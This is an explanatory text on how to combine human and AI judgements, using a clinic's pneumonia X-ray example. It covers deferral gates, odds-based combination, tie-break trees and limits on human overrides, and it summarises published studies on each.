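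If she is still at 65%, the clinic loses only half a correct answer on average for every ten extra cases it sends her instead of letting the model decide. But the clinic would learn slowly from these cases, since at one case in ten it would take 200 cases to collect 20 answers. It should therefore assume that she has recovered after a night's sleep or a proper break, and use the extra cases to check. It could also give her old X-rays with known outcomes, as in a noise audit, and learn at once how well she is reading the images.

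### Reading emotion from the body

Sensors might indicate fatigue and emotion more directly than a clock does. Researchers have linked electrical activity in the brain to mental workload, and heart rate and sweating to stress. Gaze, facial expression and voice can also show to some extent how engaged or upset a person is. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work and proposes a system that would use such signals to estimate how much a person trusts an AI. The system would then adapt the AI's explanations, for example by shortening them when the person seemed overloaded.

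Their proposal is an untested design, and it would change what the AI tells the person but not whose judgement the system relies on. They note that other researchers have classified people's trust from bodily signals but have rarely connected the results to the explanations a system gives. Neither fatigue gate uses a sensor. Mou and colleagues mention that a gate could take bodily measurements into account, and Zhang and colleagues leave fatigue sensors to future work. There is some evidence that sensors can detect stress or workload, but these studies do not show that using them would improve a gate's decisions.

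Switching to the model whenever the radiologist is stressed may not improve accuracy, because a raised pulse shows that she is agitated but not why. Suppose a sensor detects stress in 40 of the unusual cases. In 20 of them the patient's condition has alarmed her, and she is right about 19. In the other 20 she is upset about something else, and she is right about 13. The model would get 14 right in each group. If the gate switches to the model at every sign of stress, it gains one correct answer in the second group but loses five in the first, where she had seen something that the model could not.

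To avoid this, the gate would need evidence of what caused the feeling. The radiologist's note in the log, such as "grey, struggling to breathe", is better evidence of the cause than her pulse. The clinic can also check directly whether her judgements get worse in the afternoon, without measuring her body.

### Legal limits and surveillance

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and in education, except systems intended for medical or safety reasons. The prohibition applies to inferences from biometric data, which include a person's face, voice and heartbeat.

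The Act's preamble distinguishes emotions from physical states such as pain and fatigue, and gives the example of systems that detect tiredness in pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. A camera that detects drooping eyelids may therefore be lawful in a reading room, although one that detects anger is not. A clinic that wanted to detect anger for the safety of its patients would need an exception, and the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 interpret the exceptions narrowly. They allow only what is necessary and proportionate, and they exclude general monitoring of stress at work as a health or safety measure.

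A gate that uses only the time, the number of cases and past accuracy does not infer emotion, so this prohibition doesn't cover it. But the Act also classes systems as high-risk if they allocate work according to individual behaviour or monitor employees' performance, and a gate that sends a radiologist fewer cases because of her recent mistakes could fall under that description.

Even without sensors, the log records how long an expert spent on each X-ray, when she was tired and how often she was wrong. A manager could use it to decide whom to promote or dismiss. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use such records to monitor individual workers, and recommend using them only for the deferral decision. They add that a gate that takes cases away from a tired expert also reduces human oversight of the model, so the expert should remain able to override it.

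Surveillance would also make the data less reliable. A radiologist who expects the clinic to hold her notes against her may leave out that she felt uneasy about a patient, so the clinic would lose informative emotions along with uninformative ones. She might also avoid difficult cases late in the day, or report safer probabilities than the ones she believes. The clinic can reduce these risks by keeping the timing and accuracy records from her managers, letting her see what they show, and deleting them once it has estimated her usual pattern.

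## Combining the two judgements instead of choosing one

A gate uses only one judgement on each case. When it sends an unusual X-ray to the radiologist, the model's 30% estimate is ignored, and when it leaves a routine one to the model, the radiologist gives no opinion. Combining the two judgements can work better if each contains information the other lacks and they tend to be wrong on different cases.

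### What a gate cannot use

A gate has to use the recorded data to identify the cases where the person is better than the model. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that this gets harder as the person's expertise grows, because the gate has to divide the cases more finely. If the person relies on information the system doesn't have, no gate can identify all of these cases. A rule applied after the person answers can use some of that information.

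The simplest such rule is the odds formula that the clinic used to interpret her flags:

combined odds = model's odds × likelihood ratio of her opinion.

For the 200 unusual patients, the model's estimate of 30% rises to 75% if she flags the patient and falls to 10.7% if she doesn't, because her likelihood ratios are 7 for a flag and 0.28 for no flag.

If her answers are only yes or no, combining the two judgements may lead to the same decisions as choosing one. Suppose a missed illness and an unnecessary treatment are equally bad, so the clinic treats above 50%, and suppose her ratios are the same at every level of risk. Her flag then puts the risk above 50% whenever the model gives more than 12.5%, and the lack of a flag puts it below 50% whenever the model gives less than 78%. The formula therefore gives her decision between those two figures and the model's everywhere else. A gate that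 sent her only the cases between them would produce the same decisions and leave her fewer X-rays to read.

The formula does better than the gate when her answers vary in confidence. Suppose 30 of her 60 flags are confident and 28 of those patients are ill, while the other 30 are hesitant and 17 of those patients are ill. The likelihood ratios are about 33 and 3. If the model puts a patient's risk at 5%, a confident flag would raise it to 63% and a hesitant one to 14%. The clinic should treat the first patient and not the second, but a gate applied before she reads the X-rays can't distinguish them.

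### Averaging

A clinic that knows little about either judge can average their probabilities. If neither is biased, their errors have standard deviations s and t, and the correlation between the errors is ρ, then

mean squared error of the average = (s² + t² + 2ρst) / 4.

If two judges each have a typical error of 15 points, the mean squared error is 225 for either one alone. Averaging their judgements cuts it to 112.5 if the errors are independent and to 169 if their correlation is 0.5, but does not reduce it if the errors are identical. When one judge is less accurate, an equal average can be worse than the better judge alone. This happens when the worse judge's typical error is more than 1.73 times the better one's if the errors are independent, or more than 1.30 times if their correlation is 0.5.

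Averaging also misses the added evidence when two independent judgements agree. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from one alone means a 6.5% risk of disease. If their errors are independent, flags from both mean an 83.1% risk, but averaging their separate estimates still gives 6.5%.

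When one judge has all the other's information, averaging their judgements dilutes the better-informed one. The radiologist's answers for the 100 patients with identical X-rays already took the image into account, so averaging them with the model's 30% does the same harm as anchoring halfway to that figure.

### Evidence that both have already used

Multiplying the odds has the opposite weakness, because it can count the same evidence twice. The clinic avoided this by measuring the ratio of 7 among patients with the same model score, so the ratio reflects only what her flag adds to that score.

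Had the clinic measured a ratio of 7 over all its patients, part of it would have come from shadows on the image that had already raised the model's risk. One correction is to raise the ratio to a power w between 0 and 1:

combined odds = model's odds × (likelihood ratio)^w.

If w is one half, the ratio shrinks from 7 to 2.65 and the combined risk is 53%. If she has only repeated what the model found in the image, w is 0 and the risk stays at 30%. Using the full 7 would give 75% in both cases. The clinic can estimate w from its log by fitting a logistic regression that predicts illness from the logarithms of the model's odds and her likelihood ratio, where w is the coefficient on the logarithm of her ratio.

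*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) derives a correction that discounts both the AI's judgement and the person's. It treats evidence as a set of cues and defines the overlap, λ, as the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. Suppose the AI and the person each have ten equally strong cues, five of them in common, so λ is one-half. Adding their log-odds counts the five shared cues twice. If only each side's total log-odds are known, the best correction is to multiply both totals by 1/(1 + λ), which here is two-thirds. When one side has stronger evidence than the other, the two weights differ.

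Overlap is also a problem for a widely used method by Gavin Kerrigan and colleagues. It multiplies the model's probability for each diagnosis by how often the person gives the answer they gave when that diagnosis is true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For two diagnoses, this is the odds formula with w fixed at 1. The method assumes that the person's answer and the model's are independent once the true diagnosis is known. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this assumption fails as the model approaches the best possible use of the shared data, and that the combined probabilities become less calibrated. Their experiments with human labels of photographs showed the same pattern. A clinic that upgrades its model should therefore estimate w again.

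Other methods learn the dependence from data. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, built a statistical model of human and machine confidence. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts it to language models and estimates the correlation between the two sets of scores. *PLACO* (2026) combines the model's probabilities with answers from several people, because deferring to one expert isn't enough when experts make mistakes and charge for their time. Flags from two independent radiologists would raise a 30% risk to 95%, but two colleagues with the same training often notice and miss the same things, so their flags should raise it by less.

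### When a less accurate judge is worth more

Confidence helps a combined system only if it separates a person's right answers from their wrong ones. Psychologists call this ability metacognitive sensitivity, and it differs from calibration. A radiologist who is right 85% of the time and always says she is 85% sure is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't show which 15% of her answers are wrong. A clinic can correct poor calibration afterwards by relabelling her confidence levels, but relabelling can't increase her sensitivity.

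Imagine that the clinic can hire either of two radiologists, Adams or Brown, to read the 200 unusual X-rays.

| | Adams | Brown |
|---|---|---|
| Right when sure | 170 of 200 | 133 of 140 |
| Right when unsure | never unsure | 30 of 60 |
| Right overall | 170 (85%) | 163 (81.5%) |
| Right if the model decides the unsure cases | 170 (85%) | 175 (87.5%) |

Brown is less accurate than Adams but more useful. The last row assumes the model is still right 70% of the time on the cases Brown finds hard, so it gets 42 of those 60 right. If the model got fewer than 37 right, Adams would be the better choice.

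Li and Steyvers, in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, worked out when such an inversion occurs. They measure sensitivity by d, the gap between a judge's average confidence when right and when wrong, in standard deviations on a log-odds scale. It can also be expressed as the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, which is 50% for someone like Adams. If the judge's accuracy is θ and the partner is always right with probability c, the best rule follows the judge only above a certain level of confidence. The pair's accuracy is then

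c × [θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ × [1 − Φ(r)],

where r = (logit c − logit θ)/d − d/2, logit means the logarithm of the odds, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ(r) is the share of the judge's right answers that fall below the cut-off and so go to the partner, and Φ(r + d) is the share of wrong answers that do.

If the partner is the clinic's model, with c at 70%, a radiologist who is 85% accurate with a d of 1 brings the pair's accuracy to 86.6%. One who is 80% accurate with a d of 2 brings it to 88.3%. A d of 1 means that the radiologist is more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one 76% of the time, and a d of 2 raises this to 92%.

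An inversion also requires a partner with some skill. If the partner is at chance, switching to it gains nothing, so only the judge's accuracy matters. As the partner improves, sensitivity becomes more valuable.

Li and Steyvers tested the theory on noisy photographs that people and 20 versions of image-recognition programs had classified. Across 4,000 person-program pairs, predicted and actual accuracy correlated at 0.92, and people with better metacognitive sensitivity improved the pair's results even after accounting for accuracy. But the researchers tested each pair on the same images they had used to estimate what its confidence meant, which probably inflated the results. The theory also assumes that confidence is calibrated and that the rule for using it is perfect. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), they studied the AI's metacognitive sensitivity instead, asking 110 people to name the most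 common dot colour in a moving display. People made better decisions when the AI's confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Letting another person break the tie

Estimating weights takes past cases with outcomes, which many organisations lack. The hybrid confirmation tree avoids this. A person and an AI judge the case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, another person decides. If each person is right with probability p, the AI with probability m, and all errors are independent, then

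accuracy = pm + p²(1 − m) + (1 − p)mp,

average readings per case = 2 − [pm + (1 − p)(1 − m)].

In effect, the procedure is a majority vote of three in which the AI replaces one person. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a majority vote of three people on six existing data sets covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrest. The procedure was more accurate on all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. In five of the six, people's answers were more similar to each other than to the AI's, so replacing a person with the AI made the votes more independent.

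However, the AI alone beat the tree on every data set, so an organisation that cared only about accuracy should have used the AI by itself on these tasks. The argument for the tree is that at least one person approves every decision, which the law or the public may require.

A more common way to keep a person in charge is to show her the AI's answer and let her decide. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this with the tree on ten data sets containing over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tree was more accurate on all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, and by 4.45 points when the data were pooled. The tree needed a tie-break in 22% to 49% of cases.

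The difference lay in how each method resolved disagreements, which arose in about a third of cases.

| When the person's own answer and the AI's differ | AI right (21% of cases) | AI wrong (13% of cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Person sees the AI's advice and decides | 34% end up right | 80% end up right |
| Another person breaks the tie | 71% end up right | 47% end up right |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answers, which avoided some errors when the AI was wrong but caused more errors when it was right. The person and the AI disagreed in about 34 of every 100 cases. The tie-break got about 21 of these right, and the advised person got about 18 right.

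The comparison isn't quite even, because the tree sometimes uses two people and the advised person works alone. When the AI also explained its answers, the tree was clearly better in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three. All three came from a task that involved spotting fake hotel reviews. Unaided people were right 51% of the time, little better than chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time, so a human tie-breaker would often reject the AI's correct answers.

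The tie-breaker's skill matters in general. Low performers gained 17 points in the tree compared with taking AI advice when a high performer broke their ties, while middling performers lost 3.3 points when a low performer did. A hospital would therefore benefit from having trainees read scans first and reserving its senior radiologists for disagreements.

The tree helps less when errors are correlated. For the clinic's 200 unusual cases, with p at 85% and m at 70%, the formula predicts 180 correct diagnoses. But the model gives every patient in this group a 30% chance of pneumonia, which amounts to "no pneumonia", so it misses all 60 who are ill. The radiologist also misses 15 of them, and because she and the model agree on those 15, no one else reviews them. The 60 patients she flagged go to a colleague. If he is as accurate as she is and his errors are independent of hers, he diagnoses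 about 47 of them correctly. Adding the 125 healthy patients that she and the model both cleared brings the total to 172, only two more than she gets right alone.

The tree can also do more harm than the radiologist alone when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose an unnecessary treatment counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed illness as 5. Acting on the radiologist's flags alone then causes a total harm of 90. The tree raises this to about 133, because an ill patient now gets treatment only if both radiologists flag him. The clinic can fix this by lowering the level of risk at which the model votes for treatment to 17%. The model then votes to treat everyone in the group, so a flag from either radiologist is enough, and the total harm falls to about 47. This requires 140 second readings instead of 60.

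Both papers by Berger and colleagues calculated the tree's results by pairing up answers that people had already given, so nobody knew they were breaking a tie. In the clinic, 45 of the 60 patients sent to the colleague would be ill, and seeing such a high proportion of ill patients may change how he judges them.

### When the person does the combining

A radiologist who sees the model's answer has to combine it with her own judgement in her head. Correlation neglect is the error of treating two pieces of evidence as independent when they overlap. Suppose she gives a patient an even chance of pneumonia, then notices a shadow and raises it to 70%. The model also reports 70%, because of the same shadow. If she treats this as independent confirmation, she multiplies the odds again and arrives at 84%, although she has learned nothing new. Zewe (2026), in *A new model helps AI and humans team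 up effectively*, warns that a radiologist may take the AI's agreement as proof that her wrong diagnosis is right. He suggests that the software could show her the model's uncertainty and prompt her to look for other information.

Seeing the model's answer can make a person's decisions worse if she neglects the correlation between her judgement and the model's, though it could never do so if she weighed the evidence perfectly. Kong and colleagues calculate when it is best to withhold the AI's answer, when to show it, and when to let the AI decide alone. The table applies their formulas to a person who is right 85% of the time, ignores this correlation completely and trusts the AI fully, on cases where both outcomes are equally likely beforehand.

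| Share of the AI's cues the person already has | Withhold the answer if the AI's accuracy is | Show it if the accuracy is | Let the AI decide if the accuracy is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | never | below 91% | above 91% |
| 70% | below 74% | 74% to 88% | above 88% |
| 90% | below 82% | 82% to 86% | above 86% |

With 90% overlap, an AI that is right 80% of the time makes this person less accurate, because the little new information it adds doesn't make up for the double counting. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, an earlier theoretical paper by the same group, finds that for numerical estimates, showing the AI's answer is never the best option above a certain overlap, however accurate the AI is.

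Trusting the AI too little can partly offset correlation neglect, because a person who discounts the AI's answer also discounts the information she has counted twice. Training people to trust a weak, redundant AI more could therefore make their decisions worse.

Kong and colleagues tested the framework on data from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions before and after seeing an AI's response. In the 2,199 pairs of answers they analysed, accuracy rose from 61% to 82% after workers saw the response, even though they gave the AI's information only about 29% of the weight it deserved. Those who used GPT-4o reached 85.1%, while GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%. Those who used the weaker Llama-3.1-8b did about as well as that model alone.

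This was a poor test of the advice to withhold an answer because the estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. For people who trust an AI as little as these workers did, the theory predicts harm only when overlap exceeds about 86%. The data ruled out complete correlation neglect but were too imprecise to show how much of the overlap the workers noticed. A radiologist and a model that read the same image probably overlap far more than a quiz-taker and a chatbot, so the clinic should measure the overlap in its own log.

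The framework also leaves out what people learn from reading an AI's reasoning. When the researchers replaced the workers' final choices with a rule that weighed only each worker's confidence and the AI's typical accuracy on the question, accuracy rose by 2.6 points with GPT-4o but fell by 1.4 points with Llama. The workers had apparently spotted some of Llama's mistakes by reading its answers.

The clinic can avoid correlation neglect by having a program combine the radiologist's first judgement with the model's. The program can use a measured weight, while she would have to guess how much of the model's evidence she had already seen.

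### Choosing between a gate, an average and a tie-break

A clinic should usually consider the radiologist's workload first, because a gate is the only one of these methods that spares her most of the cases. If errors on the routine and ambiguous cases are independent within each group, using the tree on all 1,000 X-rays gives about 919 right answers from 1,207 readings. The gate gives 895 from 200. Each extra right answer therefore takes about 42 more readings, far too many for a clinic that would accept at most ten to avoid a mistake. But if the law already requires a radiologist to read every X-ray, the clinic should compare the tree with the 855 right answers she gets from 1,000 readings on her own. The tree then adds 64 right answers for 207 more readings, or about three readings each.

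When the clinic has both judgements on a case, it should use the model alone if the person adds almost nothing to the model's score or is close to guessing. If she does add something and the clinic has enough outcomes, it should use the odds formula with a measured weight. This takes a lot of data. Even with 200 patients, the ratio of 7 has a 95% interval from about 4 to 12, which puts a flagged patient's risk between 64% and 83%.

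When few past outcomes are available, giving two probabilities equal weight in an average is reasonable if the two judges seem about equally accurate and neither has simply included the other's evidence. If they give different yes-or-no answers, a competent colleague with time to spare can break the tie without any past data.

The clinic can also use these methods together. Its gate can send the radiologist the 200 unusual cases, and the odds formula can then combine her answers with the model's. A colleague's reading is most useful for patients whose combined risk is close to the treatment threshold, because one more opinion could change the decision.

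## Limiting how far a person can change the model's answer

Some organisations let a person who disagrees with the model override its answer, instead of using a gate or a formula. Unlimited overrides often make the answers worse, as most of the bail judges' overrides did, but a ban prevents people from using what they know. As a compromise, an organisation can limit the size of overrides, their number or the grounds for them.

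### Seven kinds of limit

| Limit | Rule the clinic might use | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on size | The radiologist can change the model's risk by at most 10 points | Overreaction to weak or striking evidence |
| One direction only | She can raise the risk but not lower it | The costlier mistake, or a known bias |
| Override budget | She has ten overrides for every 100 X-rays | Habitual overriding over small disagreements |
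| Required reason | She must name a fact on a list, and somebody checks it | Overrides that come from mood, or from evidence the model has already used |
| Second review | A colleague must agree | One person's noise and slips |
| Earned rights | Only readers whose past overrides did well can override | Confident people with poor judgement |
| Narrowed choice | She picks from the treatments that the model rates close to its favourite | Choices that are clearly bad by the model's standards |

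Each limit can also block good overrides, so it has to fit the person's errors. The clinic's radiologist overestimates risk by 10 points on average. Letting her only raise the model's risk estimate would leave this bias in place, but letting her only lower it would stop her from warning the clinic that a patient looks ill.

A rule that limits overrides in only one direction makes more sense where past overrides in that direction have mostly failed. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Forecasters who raised a system's forecast were more likely to make it worse. Those who lowered it usually improved it, particularly when the change was large.

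Judging whether a reader has earned the right to override the model takes a long record. For example, if 7 of her 20 past overrides were right, her success rate of 35% has a standard error of about 11 points, so her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 55%. A reader who has lost the right to override should still record what she would have changed, so that she can earn it back.

### One hundred risk estimates

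Suppose a temporary radiologist reads X-rays from 100 patients, and the model estimates a 30% risk for each. That estimate is correct for 95 of them, but she is easily alarmed and says 60%. The other five take a drug that weakens the immune system, which the X-rays don't show, and their true risk is 90%. She notices the drug and says 90% for those five.

Replacing the model's answers with hers adds a squared error of 30² = 900 for each of the 95 ordinary patients, while ignoring her adds 60² = 3,600 for each of the five unusual patients. If the clinic lets her move the model's answer by at most 10 points, all her answers become 40%.

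| Rule | Error on the 95 ordinary patients | Error on the 5 unusual patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free overrides | 85,500 | 0 | 85,500 |
| No overrides | 0 | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| 10-point cap | 9,500 | 12,500 | 22,000 |
| Check of reasons | 4,500 | 3,600 | 8,100 |

The cap does worse than a ban, and no other cap would do much better. With a cap of c points, where c is at most 30, the total is

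95c² + 5(60 − c)²,

which is lowest when c is 3. The total is then 17,100, only 5% less than with no overrides. A 30-point cap is even worse than free overrides, at 90,000, because it lets all the bad changes through in full and shrinks only the good ones.

A cap handles rare, large corrections badly because it limits overrides by size, and in this example the large ones are right. The five unusual patients need a change of 60 points and get 10, while the other 95 get 10 points of error that the model alone would not have made. Caps work much better when someone is usually right about the direction but goes too far. If the true risk were 40% for all 100 patients and she said 60% each time, the total squared error would be 40,000 with unlimited overrides, 10,000 with no overrides, and zero with a 10-point cap.

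The last row of the table assumes that the clinic accepts an override only if she names a fact on a list and a colleague confirms it in the patient's notes. It also assumes that this check admits 4 of the 5 good overrides and 5 of the 95 bad ones. Most of the accepted overrides are wrong, but the total error still falls by more than half because a good override removes four times as much error as a bad one adds. The check would leave less error than a ban even if it admitted 15 bad overrides. Adding the 10-point cap to the check would raise the total to 14,100.

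A check on people's reasons might work less well in practice. The neonatal nurses who recognised infections could not at first name the signs, so a list of accepted reasons would have rejected their correct intuitions. People can also find a plausible reason for almost anything. The clinic should therefore confirm that the stated fact is true and track how often overrides that cite it are right. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, a survey of 149 forecasters, similarly recommends that organisations limit adjustments, require written reasons and check the results.

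How well a budget works depends on how the person uses it. If the temporary radiologist had ten overrides and used them for her largest changes, she would cover all five unusual patients and reduce the total to 4,500. If she picked ten patients at random, the total would average 24,750, which is worse than a ban.

### Overruling a lie detector

A cap can limit the damage when people have little to add. For *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020) collected 1,640 written statements about an activity planned for the coming week. Some writers described their own plans, and others pretended that someone else's plans were theirs. The researchers trained a program on 80% of the statements, using the kinds of words in each, and tested it on the rest.

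Next, 586 online participants judged 325 of the test statements on a scale from 0 (certainly truthful) to 100 (certainly deceptive). One group worked alone. Two other groups started from the program's answer, which one group could change freely and the other could change by at most 10 points.

| Who decided | Accuracy | Lies caught | Truths recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 69% | 76% | 60% |
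| People alone | 50% | 24% | 78% |
| People who could overrule the program freely | 51% | 25% | 76% |
| People with a 10-point cap | 67% | 60% | 74% |

When participants could override the program freely, its entire advantage disappeared, because they tended to believe what they read whether or not it was true. Capping their changes at 10 points prevented most of this loss, since a change that small can reverse only a verdict that was already close. Averaging the roughly three capped judgements on each statement reversed 51 of the program's verdicts, 23 correctly and 28 incorrectly.

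People did not help even where the program was least certain. For 180 statements, the program put the chance that the writer was lying at between 40% and 60%. It was right about 62% of these, compared with 59% for the capped group and 55% for the group without a cap. But the participants were strangers to the writers and had almost no private information, so the result may not apply to someone who has met the patient.

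*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) found that letting people freely override a much more accurate system can also make its answers worse. The researchers gave 373 people verdicts on whether statements were truthful, from a fictitious AI set to be right either 89% or 54% of the time. They measured the chance that a random truthful statement would be rated more truthful than a random lie. For the 89% version, this was 0.90 for the AI alone and 0.76 for the people who saw its verdicts. With the 54% version, people did about as well as the AI.

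Participants departed furthest from the AI when it predicted with high confidence that somebody was lying. Loconte and colleagues attribute this partly to people overestimating their skill at detecting lies. They also suggest that people assume honesty by default and hesitate to accuse someone because of the social consequences.

### People accept a model they can slightly change

A ban on overrides can backfire if people respond by ignoring the model. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict how students had ranked on a maths test. They told participants that the available statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most participants had to choose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their pay.

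Only 32% of people chose the model when they could not change its predictions, compared with 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could replace 10 of the 20 predictions (an override budget). In a second study, with 816 people, the size of the cap on adjustments hardly mattered. In that study, 47% chose a model they could not change, while 71%, 71% and 68% chose one they could adjust by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles, respectively.

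This increase in acceptance can outweigh the accuracy lost by letting people change the model's answer. Suppose many radiologists face the 100 risk estimates, and those who reject the model use their own answers. If 32% accept a model they cannot change, the average total error is 63,900. If 76% accept one they can change by up to 10 points, the average is 37,240, although this cap increases error for those who would have accepted the model without being able to change it. A 2-point cap would reduce the average to about 33,600 if people accepted it as readily.

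Dietvorst and colleagues also tested whether people would keep using a model after seeing its mistakes. In a third study, 818 people made one round of predictions, learned how far off they had been and chose a method for the next round. The average error was 17.9 percentiles for those who chose capped adjustments, 20.3 for unlimited adjustments, 24.5 for their own predictions and 18.2 for the model alone. These groups may have differed in other ways because people chose their own methods, but the researchers had randomly assigned people to be offered either capped or unlimited adjustments, and those offered capped adjustments did better.

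The participants had the same nine facts about each student as the model. Dietvorst and colleagues warn that a tight cap may not improve accuracy when forecasters have important information that the algorithm lacks.

### Which overrides make money

Shops offer a better test of private information, because their staff may know about a trend or a local need before it appears in the sales data. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020) describes an experiment at a car parts retailer. A program recommended removing certain products from certain stores, and the retailer's merchants could overrule it. For each of nearly 4,400 products, the retailer followed the program in a random 15% of stores and the merchants in the others.

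The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised it for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones. A new product has little sales history for a program to learn from, which may explain the difference.

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025) reports the opposite overall result at a spare-parts chain, where merchants could change the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm used. Their changes raised profitability by 4.92% compared with full automation. Changing an input may be safer than replacing a decision, because the algorithm still does the rest of the calculation. However, the two experiments differed in other ways, so comparing them does not establish that input changes are safer.

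In the web appendix to the later paper, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele work out when such changes reduce the scatter of a forecast's errors. If ε is the forecast's error and η is the merchant's change, the variance of the new error is

var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η).

The change helps only if cov(ε, η) is below −½ var(η). Merchants must therefore raise forecasts that are too low and lower those that are too high reliably enough to outweigh the noise they add. In this experiment, their changes added a variance of about 2,361 and removed about 4,130. Someone with real private information can still fail to improve the forecast by using that information too erratically.

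The 24 merchants dealt with 17,476 products, and the fifth with the highest gross margins in the previous year accounted for 97% of the net gain. On some low-margin products, the merchants' changes reduced profits. Allowing changes only to the top fifth would have kept almost all the benefit, and the company could have identified those products in advance. High-margin products have more profit to gain, but the merchants also improved the forecasts. In the higher-margin half, they reduced the average squared error from 2.55 to 1.81 on the appendix's scale. In the other half, it rose from 2.18 to 2.69, though that rise could be chance.

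Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, tested a way to screen individual overrides at Zalando, a large online fashion retailer. An algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country, and category managers can propose a lower price. Other managers approve these proposals in batches that can contain thousands of products, without examining each price, so they won't catch a bad override.

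The researchers ranked the proposals by how the predicted profit margin at the manager's price compared with the margin at the algorithm's price. Their first, 15-day experiment covered about 33,000 products with proposals in the worse-ranked half. Blocking these proposals raised profit by 237%, although revenue fell by 60%. The second experiment covered 650,000 products for 13 days and blocked proposals regardless of rank. For the products with proposals, revenue fell by 38%, with no clear change in profit. Blocking the better-ranked half reduced profit, while blocking the worse-ranked half seemed to raise it, though this time the gain was not statistically significant.

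Zalando's managers follow fashion trends that the algorithm can't observe, but they set the same discount in every country, which suits some markets badly. Huelden and colleagues therefore recommend screening the overrides instead of accepting or blocking all of them. Their experiments were too short to show what the company eventually earned on the clothes that blocking left unsold. Ranking overrides using the company's forecasts could also mean rejecting one because the manager knows something the forecasts omit. A clinic that screened overrides this way should still accept a poorly scored one if a colleague confirms the unusual fact behind it.

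### Choosing from a shortlist

Another approach is to let the person make the final choice, but only among options that the model rates highly. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested this on a series of decisions in which each choice affects the next. An AI scores the options, and the system rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1. Besides the AI's favourite, an option stays on the shortlist if

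its score + W ≥ the best score − ε,

where W is a small random boost and ε sets the person's freedom. When ε is 0, usually only the AI's favourite and any near-ties remain. When ε is 1, the person can choose anything.

In the experiment, 1,600 people each played ten games in which a fire spread across a map of 100 squares. At every step, the player chose one burning square to put out, and the system greyed out squares the AI rated too far below the best. The shortlist worked best with ε at about 0.1. By a measure based on how many squares caught fire, players with that shortlist did about 30% better than players who could choose any burning square, and 2.3% better than the AI alone.

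The players therefore achieved complementarity without having to judge when to trust the AI, which had far outperformed unaided players. The AI and the players had the same map, so the extra 2.3% probably came from players choosing well among squares that the AI rated almost equally. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers measured it on the same games they used to find the best ε. The experiment also covered only one simple game.

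Straitouri and colleagues wrote a program to find a good ε with fewer trials. It tests the midpoint of each range of values, discards the ranges that do clearly worse than the best, halves the others and repeats. It can discard a whole range after testing only its midpoint because the random boost makes average results change gradually as ε changes. Still, their example run was allowed 30,000 games. A clinic with 1,000 X-rays could compare only a few values of ε.

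Like a cap, a shortlist works badly when the person knows about a rare exception. If an X-ray looks clear, the model may give hospital treatment such a low score that it drops off the list. The radiologist then can't choose it for a patient who is struggling to breathe.

### Should people keep an unrestricted veto?

Under any of these limits, the clinic will sometimes act on an answer that its radiologist believes is wrong. One objection is that if she has to answer to the patient or a court for a decision, she needs the power to change it, or she will take the blame for something she could not prevent. Another is that the model predicts only pneumonia, while she may want to admit a patient for another reason, such as that he lives alone.

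The model can also fail completely. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, mention pricing algorithms that put a textbook on sale for $23 million and thousands of other products for a penny each, a mistake that cost many small vendors up to £100,000. A manager allowed to change those prices by only 10% could not have corrected them.

One reply is that a veto protects people only if its holder uses it well. Participants who could freely overrule the lie detector reduced its accuracy to that of a coin flip. Even if they considered a false accusation worse than a missed lie, that would not fully justify their overrides. Out of 100 lies and 100 truths, the program would miss 24 lies and make 40 false accusations, while the participants would miss 75 lies and make 24 false accusations. The participants do better only if a false accusation is more than about three times as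 bad as a missed lie. But in that case it would be better still to believe everybody, which would miss all 100 lies and accuse nobody falsely.

The clinic can limit how far the radiologist changes the estimated risk of pneumonia but let her use her own values to decide what to do about that risk. For example, she could admit the patient who lives alone.

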